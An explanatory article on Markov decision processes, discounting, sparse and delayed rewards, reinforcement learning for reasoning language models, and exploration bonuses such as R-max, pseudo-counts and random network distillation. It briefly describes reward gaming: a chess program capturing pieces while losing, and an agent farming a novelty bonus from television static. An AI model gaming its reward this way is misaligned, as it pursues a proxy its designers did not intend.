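# Sparse and delayed reward in Markov decision processes, and when maximising reward gives optimal behaviour

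## What a Markov decision process specifies

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of making repeated decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. It came out of operations research in the 1950s and is now the usual way to state a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything outside its direct control is called its environment.

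Suppose one program learning chess plays each game to the end and then receives a single number, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, while another has a coach who approves or disapproves of its moves as it plays. The number gives almost no information about any particular move, but it always matches the result of the game. The coach's reactions give much more information and come within seconds, but some of them are mistaken. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, called the reward in an MDP informationally "poor yet flawless", and a human trainer's signal rich yet flawed. Whether "flawless" is the right word depends on what an MDP contains.

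### The six parts

Knox and Stone write an MDP as a list of six things, (S, A, T, γ, D, R).

S is the set of states. In chess, a state is the position on the board, plus whose turn it is, whether each side may still castle, and any other history the rules depend on. The state must include this extra information because a Markov decision process requires the Markov property, which means that the current state and action fix the probabilities of everything that comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this property as a restriction on the state rather than on the process. A state has the property if it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If castling rights were left out, two situations with different legal continuations would become one state, even though the right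 move in one may be wrong in the other.

A is the set of actions, here the legal moves. Removing an action can lower the best result the agent could achieve but can never raise it.

The transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a program learning chess, the opponent is part of T, since the program's move and the opponent's reply together produce the next position the program faces. Replacing a beginner with a grandmaster therefore changes the MDP, even though the rules of chess stay the same. A trap that was the best move against the beginner may lose against the grandmaster.

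γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of waiting. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Near 1, distant rewards count almost in full.

D is the distribution of start states. Ordinary chess has one starting position, while a variant that shuffles the back rank has many. A program learning the variant would gather experience in different positions, but the same moves would be good in any given position.

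The reward function R gives the number R(s, a, s′) that the agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Changing R changes the agent's goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to take them even if doing so loses the game. The model does not specify whether R matches what its designers wanted.

### Policies, returns and values

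A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is the sum of that stream from some point on, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of waiting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

D, T and sometimes the policy introduce randomness, so the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The agent aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over this randomness.

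Episodic tasks, such as games of chess, break into separate runs. Each run ends in a terminal state, and the next begins with a fresh draw from D. Continuing tasks, such as controlling the temperature of a data center, have no natural end. In a continuing task with γ = 1, the sum of rewards can grow without limit, and infinite sums can't be used to rank policies. The sum stays finite when γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the traditional practice as γ < 1 for continuing tasks and γ = 1 for episodic ones.

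The same physical problem can be treated as an episodic or a continuing task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a cart that must keep a pole from falling over. In the episodic version, the reward can be +1 for every step until the pole falls. In the continuing version, with discounting, the reward can be −1 at each fall and 0 the rest of the time. In both versions, the agent does best by keeping the pole up as long as it can.

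The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

An agent moves through a corridor of ten cells. In each cell, the correct action moves it forward and the only other action ends the episode with a reward of 0. The correct action in the tenth cell gives a reward of 1, and the earlier correct actions give 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct path is worth 1 from the tenth cell, 0.9 from the ninth, because the reward is one step away, and 0.81 from the eighth. From the first cell, it is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387. The wrong action is worth 0 in every cell.

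Working backwards like this is the Bellman optimality equation in miniature. In words: under best play, a state is worth as much as its best action, and an action is worth its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected worth of the state it leads to. In symbols, with V∗ for state values under best play and the sum running over possible next states s′:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γV∗(s′)]

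There is one such equation for each state, so n states give n equations in n unknowns. The version for action values is

Q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)]

Q∗ is difficult to obtain, but an agent that knew it could choose the best action without looking ahead, because its values already account for future reward. In the first cell of the corridor, the agent would compare 0.387 with 0 and move on, without knowing that there were nine more cells.

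### The discount factor is part of the task

If the exit in the first cell gives a reward of 0.2 instead of 0, the best action depends on γ. At γ = 0.9, going on is worth 0.387 and leaving is worth 0.2, so the agent should go on. At γ = 0.8, going on is worth 0.8⁹ = 0.134, so the agent should leave. The best action changes at about γ = 0.836, even though the cells, actions and rewards stay the same.

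The literature has several examples like this. In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) use a continuing process with a choice between +1 now and +2 five steps later. They conclude that γ changes the problem being solved by algorithms that act greedily on discounted values. In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent chooses between a printer loop and a mail loop. The mail loop earns more reward, but the agent picks the printer loop whenever γ is below about 0.8027.

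Knox and Stone write that reward, along with the transition function, determines optimal behaviour. Strictly, optimal behaviour also depends on γ, which is in their tuple and enters through their definition of return. R and γ can also substitute for each other to some extent. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that, given any reward function and discount factor, one can switch to any other discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and construct a second reward function that keeps exactly the same optimal policies. In the corridor at γ = 0.8, raising the final reward from 1 to 1.5 makes the correct path worth 0.201, so continuing is again optimal by a small margin.

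*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) treats γ as artificial, part of the solution method rather than the task, in settings where the real aim is the best average reward per step. On that view γ only has to be high enough, and about 0.83 was enough in the paper's grid-navigation task. It seems to me that the disagreement is less about the mathematics than about what the people who set the task care about, since an agent that maximises discounted return at γ = 0.8 will leave the corridor early on either view. Pitis also points out that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is suitable as a general model of human preferences.

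Setting γ = 1 to be safe can remove the incentive to finish a task quickly. An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot in a maze that gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and shows no improvement at escaping. An escape after ten thousand steps has the same return as the shortest one.

A language model that reasons its way to an answer faces the same trade-off. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) models this as an MDP. A state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. At γ = 1, the expected return is the chance of a correct answer, regardless of length. With γ slightly below 1, the shorter of two equally accurate answers has the higher expected return. If γ is too low, the optimal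 policy gives up accuracy to finish sooner. In the paper's toy example, one policy always succeeds, on its third or fourth action, and another finishes on its second action and succeeds with probability p. If p = 0.8 and the reliable policy is equally likely to take three or four actions, its expected return at γ = 0.9 is 0.770, against 0.720 for the faster policy. At γ = 0.8, the returns are 0.576 and 0.640, so the faster policy is optimal. In the paper's experiments on mathematics benchmarks, discounting the correctness reward substantially reduced the average length of responses and left accuracy on the first attempt about the same.

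Some changes to R leave the set of optimal policies unchanged. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives two examples: multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant to all of them. The in-general claim about adding a constant requires a process that never ends. Suppose 0.1 is subtracted from every reward in the original corridor, where every exit gives a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, walking the whole length is then worth 0.387 − 0.651 = −0.264, while leaving at once is worth −0.1, so the agent should leave. If it kept losing 0.1 per step forever after the episode ended, every policy would lose the same total of 1 and the ranking would not change. Adding a small "time penalty" to an episodic task therefore changes the task and may change the best policy.

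### One policy that is best from every state

Even with γ fixed, it is not obvious that there is a single best policy. One policy might do better than another from some states and worse from others, and a policy could in principle use the whole history of the run, not just the current state.

If S and A are finite, γ is below 1 and the aim is to maximise expected return, then there is a policy that has the highest possible value from every state. Grand-Clément calls this result the "fundamental theorem of MDPs", and Naik and colleagues credit Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) with proving that such a policy exists. The policy doesn't need memory or randomness, because one fixed action per state is enough.

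Grand-Clément's short proof starts with any guess at the values of all the states and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from that guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their replacements differ by at most γd. Repeating the step therefore brings every guess closer to one set of values, V∗, which must be the only solution. A policy that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state has value V∗. No policy, even one with memory, can do better from any state. If a policy takes one step from state s and then receives V∗ of the state it reaches, it gets at most V∗(s), because V∗(s) is already the maximum over single steps. The same bound holds for any number of steps n. Whatever comes after n steps is weighted by γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the bound also holds for a policy that never stops.

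Repeating the squeezing step gives an algorithm called value iteration, whose speed depends on γ. Reducing the initial error to a hundredth of its size takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. But each round has to visit every state, so an optimal policy can exist and still be impractical to compute. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* puts backgammon at about 10²⁰ states and estimates that the fastest computers of the time would take thousands of years to solve its Bellman equation.

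The finiteness of S is the easiest condition to relax. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the existence result for any discrete set of states with finitely many actions. Episodic tasks of bounded length also fit, even at γ = 1, if the same position at two different times counts as two states.

To guarantee an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the objective must be *expected* return and the agent must observe the full state. For objectives that also account for risk, *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that such a policy may not exist. When the agent sees only part of the state, as in poker, *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes that in general no policy based on the current observation alone is best from every underlying state.

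The theorem also allows many optimal policies. Grand-Clément distinguishes a policy that is optimal for one particular D from a *uniformly* optimal policy, which is optimal for every D. In the corridor with the 0.2 exit and γ = 0.8, an agent that starts in the first cell should leave immediately. Its policy for the other nine cells doesn't affect its return, so the policy can be optimal even if it chooses bad actions there. Similarly, TD-Gammon, a program that reached exceptional skill at backgammon, might play very badly in positions that never come up against experts, according to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

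### When the start states matter

The expected return of a policy is the average of its state values, weighted by the start-state distribution D. A uniformly optimal policy, which has the highest value in every state, therefore has the highest expected return under any D. Designers can choose easier start states to help an agent learn, and that policy will still be optimal.

All of this assumes that the agent can use any policy, choosing its action in each state independently of its choices in other states. A small neural network that plays chess can't do this. It has far fewer parameters than there are chess positions, so a change that improves its move in one position alters its moves in others. The network probably can't represent the optimal policy, in which case the best achievable result is the best policy it can represent.

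In an extreme case, the agent cannot tell the cells of the corridor apart, so it must either always move on or always leave. With the 0.2 exit still in the first cell and γ = 0.8, always leaving is better from the first cell (0.2 against 0.134), but always moving on is better from the fifth (0.8⁵ = 0.328 against 0). Which policy is better overall therefore depends on D. If nine episodes in ten start in the first cell and the rest in the fifth, always leaving is better, by 0.180 to 0.154. If the starts are split evenly between the two cells, always moving on is better, by 0.231 to 0.100. An agent that could tell the cells apart would leave from the first and move on from all the others, whatever D was.

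Naik and colleagues make this the central point of their case against discounting. Comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order, and a restricted class usually contains no policy that is at least as good as all the others in every state. "The best representable policy" is therefore undefined until someone chooses weights for the states. For continuing tasks they think D is a poor choice of weights, because a long-lived agent may never see its start states again, and they would maximise average reward instead. I find this persuasive for continuing tasks but much less so for episodic ones, where every run begins with a draw from D. They themselves accept that the sum of rewards over an episode is a natural objective for episodic tasks.

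In the language-model setting of Ayoub and colleagues, D is the distribution of questions, and accuracy is an average over it. They define optimality relative to a class of policies as well as to an MDP, which suits a model of limited size. The questions in D and their frequencies therefore affect which mistakes the best available policy will make.

Fixing D makes the best restricted policy well defined, but a learner may still not reach it. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (2026) describes simple examples in which a restricted class has poor local optima, which are policies that no small adjustment improves even though the class contains much better ones. It also reports that there have been few strong theoretical results for such classes.

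## What makes a reward sparse and what makes it delayed

In many MDPs, the rewards an agent receives along the way give it very little information for finding a good policy. In chess, every move that leaves the game unfinished earns 0, and only the last move earns +1 or −1 (or 0 for a stalemate). Knox and Stone use this example to explain why people often call MDP reward sparse and delayed.

The reward is sparse because the agent rarely receives discriminating reward, meaning reward that differs between better and worse actions. Giving away the queen on move 12 earns 0, and so does the best move available. The reward is delayed because it arrives many steps after the actions that caused it, so the agent learns nothing about move 12 until the game ends. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a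 single final reward gives the same or similar supervision to every step. After a loss, the −1 applies to good opening moves as much as to the blunder that lost the game.

The reward in the ten-cell corridor is sparse because an agent that acts at random collects it on average once in 1,024 episodes. It is also delayed, because the first correct action comes nine steps before the one that produces the reward.

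### Each property without the other

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often confuse sparse reward with delayed reward. It is easy to construct a task with only one of the two.

Suppose an agent faces 10,000 buttons. One gives a reward of 1 immediately, the others give 0, and the episode ends after a single press. It is therefore clear which action earned the reward, but an agent pressing at random needs 10,000 presses on average to receive it once.

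Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, built a task whose reward is delayed but not sparse. In the basic version, the agent sees a random number between 0 and 1 at each of 256 steps and earns a reward of 1 if it names which of eight intervals the number falls in. They then delay every reward by k steps and deliver any outstanding rewards when the episode ends. Random guessing still earns about 32 rewards per episode, so the reward isn't rare. But at k = 10, a reward that arrives before the end of the episode is for a guess made ten steps earlier, so an agent that credits its latest guess credits the wrong one. Without discounting, the delay changes neither the episode's total reward nor the best policy, but performance still got worse as the delay grew.

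The same delay did not steadily reduce performance in a pole-balancing task, which Wang and colleagues think may be inherently robust to late reward. This may be because a pole that is upright now was usually upright a few steps ago, so crediting the wrong step does little harm.

Pignatelli and colleagues describe this distinction in terms of depth and density. Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. Density is low when most actions have little influence on the outcome, either because few states or sequences reach the goal or because what happens next depends mostly on chance. They also distinguish two reasons for depth. An agent that picks up a key must still find and open the right door before the key is useful, whereas a guess in the interval task is already right or wrong and only the reward is delayed.

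### Mountain Car and the trouble with counting zeros

Mountain Car is a standard test problem, and Knox and Stone use it for their experiments. A car starts near the bottom of a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one of them. It can't drive straight up, so it must go back and forth to build momentum. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the three actions are to accelerate one way, accelerate the other way or do neither. The reward is −1 at every step except the final one at the goal, so the best policy is the one that reaches the goal fastest.

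In Mountain Car, every action earns −1 until the car first reaches the goal, so the rewards up to that point give the agent no reason to prefer rocking back and forth to sitting at the bottom. A constant reward doesn't discriminate between actions, whether the constant is 0 or −1. The agent can find out that some ways of driving reach the goal in fewer steps only after it has reached the goal. Counting zeros would still make Mountain Car one of the least sparse tasks, because nearly all its rewards are non-zero.

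Counting can also make a reward seem sparse when it isn't. A person training an agent may press a button only now and then. Knox and Stone accept that human signals can be "sparsely delivered" in this way, but they don't call them sparse, because each one separates approved from disapproved behaviour.

### Measuring the information in a return

Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this objection into a definition. They note that few papers define sparse reward precisely, and that those that do typically define it as a reward near some goal state and 0 everywhere else. As a counterexample, they add the same constant to every reward in such a task. This removes the zeros, but the best policy is the same and no easier to learn. As before, this holds only when the agent can't change the length of the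 episode. Adding the negated distance to the goal as extra reward also removes the zeros, but on a large grid it makes learning easier, because steps towards the goal and away from it now lead to different returns.

Their measure compares two probability distributions over the return, Z. One is the distribution given the state and the action, and the other is the distribution given the state alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D_KL, is a standard measure of the gap between two distributions and is 0 when they are identical. Averaging it over the states and actions that a policy visits gives

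I(A; Z | S) = E[ D_KL( p(Z | s, a) ‖ p(Z | s) ) ]

Information sparsity is measured by the average number of bits an action carries about the return that follows it. A task is ε-information-sparse if this number is at most ε for every policy the agent might start with. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change the measure, because it shifts the distribution of returns given the state and action by the same amount as the distribution given the state alone. If every attempt at Mountain Car stops after 200 steps and a beginner never reaches the goal in that time, the measure is 0.

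When an agent acts at random in the corridor, its action in the tenth cell determines the return, so it gives 1 bit of information about the return. The action in the ninth cell gives 0.31 bits, and the action in the first cell gives about 0.001. The average is 0.0056 bits per action because the agent spends most of its time in the first few cells.

Under this definition, sparsity is a matter of degree and depends on the learner as well as the task. Pignatelli and colleagues restate it with a maximum over all policies instead of just the initial ones. That includes a policy that tosses a coin in the first cell and then acts correctly in the other nine, which gets 0.18 bits per action, over thirty times as much as the random agent. A beginner would have to solve nine tenths of the task to get that policy, so the original definition better describes the difficulty of starting from nothing.

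Delay hardly affects the measure. Holding back rewards by ten steps in the interval task changes it very little, because the reward for a guess is still part of the return that follows the guess. The measure is also only theoretical so far. Arumugam and colleagues leave open how learning algorithms should use it, and Pignatelli and colleagues found no empirical evidence that the divergence in its definition is a useful measure of credit in practice.

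### Noise, deception and hidden state

A frequent, immediate reward can still be hard to learn from if it is noisy. Suppose a judge marks every action right or wrong at once but gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, at random. If half the actions are right, each verdict carries 0.53 bits of information instead of 1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies this kind of problem by deliberately corrupting the rewards of language models that learn to write code. Random errors average out as the agent repeats an action, but averaging doesn't help an agent that receives 0 for everything.

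Deceptive reward distinguishes between actions but favours the wrong ones early in learning. Suppose the corridor has an exit worth 0.2 in the first cell, with γ = 0.9. The best policy moves on and gets 0.387. A beginner who acts at random after moving on reaches the end once in 512 attempts, so its average return for moving on is about 0.0008, less than 1/250 of the return for leaving. The information measure is about half a bit per action here, some ninety times its value in the original corridor, because returns now depend strongly on the first action. It measures only the strength of that dependence, which can still lead a beginner to the wrong action. Using negated distance to the goal as the reward would have the same fault in Mountain Car, where the car sometimes has to back away from the goal to reach it.

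When state is hidden, the agent lacks information about its situation rather than about the reward. Wang and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent learns at the start which way to turn, walks down a passage eight steps long and then has to choose at a fork. A correct turn brings a reward immediately, and a guess is right half the time, so the reward is neither rare nor late. But the agent can only guess at the fork unless it remembers the instruction. Such a task is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

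### When a late reward breaks the Markov property

The late reward in chess is compatible with the Markov property. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that each state carries forward whatever affects the result until it appears as a reward. The reward at checkmate depends only on the last position and the last move.

The property fails when the reward depends on something that the current state and action don't record. This happens in the interval task with delay, where the reward arriving now depends on a number and a guess from k steps ago. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, and the robot can't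 observe why.

Adding the missing facts to the state fixes this. The coffee robot's state needs one extra yes-or-no entry for whether a request is outstanding. The interval task's state needs a list of the last k rewards earned but not yet received, which at k = 10 multiplies the number of states by up to 1,024. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same method for agents that see the state late or whose actions take effect late. Adding the most recent actions to the state gives an ordinary MDP again, but with three actions and a ten-step delay, this multiplies the number of states by 59,049.

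An agent doesn't always need the extra entries to act well. The coffee robot needs them because the right action depends on whether there is a request, but the interval agent doesn't, because the right guess depends only on the number in front of it. The list would help it predict its next reward without changing what it should do. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that networks with memory did no better than a network without memory when rewards came late.

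A designer who knows the reward rule can add the right entries to the state by hand. For an agent that doesn't know the rule, *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* presents algorithms that learn a finite automaton from experience. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed number of internal conditions as events occur, and its current condition becomes part of the agent's state.

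### One verdict after thousands of tokens

Language models that learn to reason face an extreme version of the chess problem. In the MDP that Ayoub and colleagues use, each token is an action and only the finished answer receives a reward. *RAPID* (2025) also assumes a reward that comes once the output is complete, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, but it treats the problem as an MDP with a single step, in which the whole response is one action. The reward is then not delayed, but the model has to choose from an astronomical number of possible actions. The training data are the same under either description, so how delayed the reward is depends partly on what counts as an action.

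*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) compares this kind of outcome reward with process reward, which scores the steps along the way. The task is to find a path through a network of linked points. The outcome reward is 1 for reaching the target if every step was valid. The process reward also gives 1 for reaching the target, but immediately subtracts 1 for any step between unlinked points. Checking a link is easy, but for mathematics and code, *RAPID* cites evidence that process rewards may not be effective because it is hard to predict whether a partial answer is on the right track.

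The number of tokens a model generates before it receives a reward varies widely. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), responses to a set of mathematics problems averaged between 433 and 557 tokens after training. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) capped responses at 16,000 tokens, a limit that fewer than 10% of attempts exceeded at the start. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains models to judge code, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 training steps when nothing controlled its length. The share of attempts that aborted, nearly always because they ran out of time, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%.

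A language model can lengthen the delay before its reward as it learns, by writing longer responses. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a model with a trillion parameters kept writing longer responses even to simple questions that it had answered correctly at the first attempt. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but increased the reward only marginally. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, however, responses got shorter during training.

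A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit, however long the response. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines of cheaper ways to retrain models, uses this limit to estimate how much a model can learn from training on such verdicts. About 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each give at most 320,000 bits. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, which give at most 5.3 million bits. The study found that adjusting very few parameters was enough to match full retraining, as one would expect if there is so little information to store.

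The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model can learn less than 0.0001 bits per token from reasoning training, assuming responses of more than 10,000 tokens. For most of ordinary pretraining, in which a model predicts the next token of existing text, the estimate is about 3 bits per token. These are upper limits, as the article stresses, and a bit about whether an answer is correct may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment. Graded rewards for partial success could raise the limit for reasoning training.

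A verdict carries a full bit on average only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08. The random agent in the corridor succeeds in one episode in 1,024, so it gets 0.011 bits per episode. This matches the earlier figure of 0.0056 bits per action, because an episode lasts two actions on average.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's blog post, calls it puzzling that training on so little information works. It probably works partly because pretraining gives the model a policy that already solves some of the problems, so some verdicts differ from others. A model that produced random tokens would almost never write a correct proof, so almost all its verdicts would be 0. On problems that even the pretrained model never solves, every attempt earns 0, and the verdicts carry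 no information however many attempts it makes.

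## Finding a reward that is rarely given

When every attempt earns 0, an agent has no reward to learn from. Suppose an agent in the ten-cell corridor keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every cell and action, all starting at 0. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus γ times its best estimate for the next cell. Until the first success, the reward and the next cell's best estimate are both 0, so the estimates never change and the two actions stay tied in every cell. A policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly, has the same problem because it changes the probability of an action in proportion to the return that followed, and a return of 0 produces no change.

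The first success therefore has to come by luck. Random choice succeeds once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 episodes in the corridor, and once in 1,048,576 with twenty cells. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, ran a standard policy-gradient learner on the same task, which they call the "blind cliff walk", and found that the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with the number of cells.

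Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure. To reach the first key, the player has to get down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of completing each part. Random play earns the first reward about once in half a million steps.

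### Exploring on purpose

An agent that chooses at random spends most of its episodes repeating earlier mistakes. If it recognised each cell and remembered where its actions led, it could avoid every action that had ended an episode, so each failure would rule out one wrong action. The corridor has only ten wrong actions, so the agent would reach the reward by its eleventh episode at the latest. With twenty cells, it would need at most twenty-one episodes instead of about a million.

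Avoiding known mistakes isn't always enough, because exploring can bring negative rewards. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat that starts at the top left of an N × N grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. It reaches a chest at the bottom right only if it goes right every time. The chest holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Each move right also gives a reward of −0.01/N. As in the corridor, the agent has to find out in each cell which action goes left and which goes right.

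An agent that always does what looks best on average never reaches the chest, since the chest is worth 0 on average and getting there loses some reward. Adding random actions gets it there eventually, but the number of episodes needed grows as 2ᴺ, which is about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. An agent that explores only when the next step will reveal something new also fails. Once it knows which action goes right from the first cell, going right again loses a little reward and reveals nothing immediately, so it stops. The agent has to take several uninformative steps for what it may learn at the end, which Osband and colleagues call deep exploration. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it sees otherwise does this automatically, and learns the best policy within N episodes.

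### Why optimism gives a guarantee

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) turned this kind of optimism into a general algorithm. Its theorem covers two-player games, with an MDP as the special case in which the opponent has only one action. The agent begins with a model in which every action in every state gives the highest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to an imaginary state where the rewards stay at Rmax forever. It computes and follows the best policy for this model. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough to estimate where the action leads, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the observed frequencies and computes a new policy.

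If the agent's policy keeps to actions the agent has tried often, the model is accurate for those actions. The model overrates all other actions, and the policy still scored highest in it, so no other policy can do much better in reality. If the policy doesn't keep to those actions, it has a fair chance of soon reaching an action the agent has tried too rarely, and the agent learns something about it. This second case can't go on forever, because the number of state-action pairs is finite and each needs only a limited number of trials. The agent doesn't need to know which case it is in.

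Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent comes within 2ε of the best average reward after a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the mixing time T. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps a good policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run level. The agent must always recognise which state it is in and must know Rmax in advance, though they believe the need to know Rmax can be removed. They consider the result interesting mainly when every state can be reached from every other. If one wrong action leads permanently to a bad region, no learner without prior knowledge can be expected to avoid that action on the first try.

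For discounted MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, count the steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the optimal one. With S and A now standing for the numbers of states and actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound for R-max is

Õ( S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) )

S²A appears because the agent has to estimate a transition probability for every combination of a state, an action and a next state.

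For the ten-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to 2 × 10¹¹ steps, while an agent that acts at random finds the reward after about 2,000. Strehl and colleagues warn that such worst-case bounds can be too conservative, and here the bound is useless as a forecast, but it does show how the number of steps grows with the problem. If the corridor doubles to twenty cells and γ rises to 0.95, which keeps the reward's discounted value from the first cell about the same, the bound grows by a factor of 256. The number of episodes the random agent needs to find the reward grows by a factor of 1,024. Doubling the corridor again, with γ raised to match, multiplies the bound by another 256 and the number of episodes by about a million.

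Even polynomial growth in the number of steps is too much for most games. Strehl and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to SA. An agent that treated each of backgammon's 10²⁰ states separately would never finish exploring them. Practical methods still use optimism to guide exploration, but without a polynomial bound on the number of steps.

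### Bonuses for unfamiliar states

The simplest such method adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks as the agent repeats an action in a state. A common choice is β/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the bonus is 1 for the first try, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. These bonuses differ between actions from the beginning, so the agent has something to learn from before it finds a reward. They also enter the estimates of Q, so a large bonus in the eighth cell of the corridor raises the estimated value of the actions that lead there.

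In a video game, though, the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, so nearly every count is 0 and every screen looks equally new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a "pseudo-count". They train a density model, which estimates how probable each screen is given the screens so far. If the model gives a screen probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ just afterwards, the pseudo-count is

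N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a model that only records frequencies, a screen seen once in 100 has ρ = 1/100 and ρ′ = 2/101, and the formula gives a count of exactly 1. A model that generalises also gives a fairly high count to a new screen that resembles familiar ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most published agents had scored close to zero on average, an agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. One run consistently scored 6,600.

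Another family of bonuses uses prediction error. A neural network usually predicts badly on inputs unlike those it has trained on, so a large error is evidence that the agent is somewhere new. A bonus based on predicting the next screen, the most obvious target, fails when that screen is partly random. An agent could watch television static and collect the bonus forever, because static is unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

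*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by changing what the network has to predict. A second network, whose random weights stay fixed, turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the first network learns to reproduce them. The numbers depend only on the current screen, so randomness in what happens next doesn't add to the prediction error. The error falls on screens like those the agent has seen often and stays high on unfamiliar ones.

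They tested this in Montezuma's Revenge with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action so that the agent can't rely on memorising a sequence of moves. Their agent averaged 8,152 points after about two billion frames, against 4,753 for an average human and 2,497 for PPO (a standard policy-gradient algorithm) without a bonus. Another agent, which received a bonus for errors in predicting what came next, averaged 400. It kept going back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict whether one more step would carry it across the boundary.

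It is less clear how much of this progress came from better bonuses. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and found that pseudo-counts matched the newer ones, scoring about 5,000 points within 200 million frames. Its version of random network distillation left out other techniques that had mattered in the original, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to that method. But every bonus scored higher than its inventors had reported, mostly because the underlying agent was stronger. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) is an attempt to make the bonus itself more consistent.

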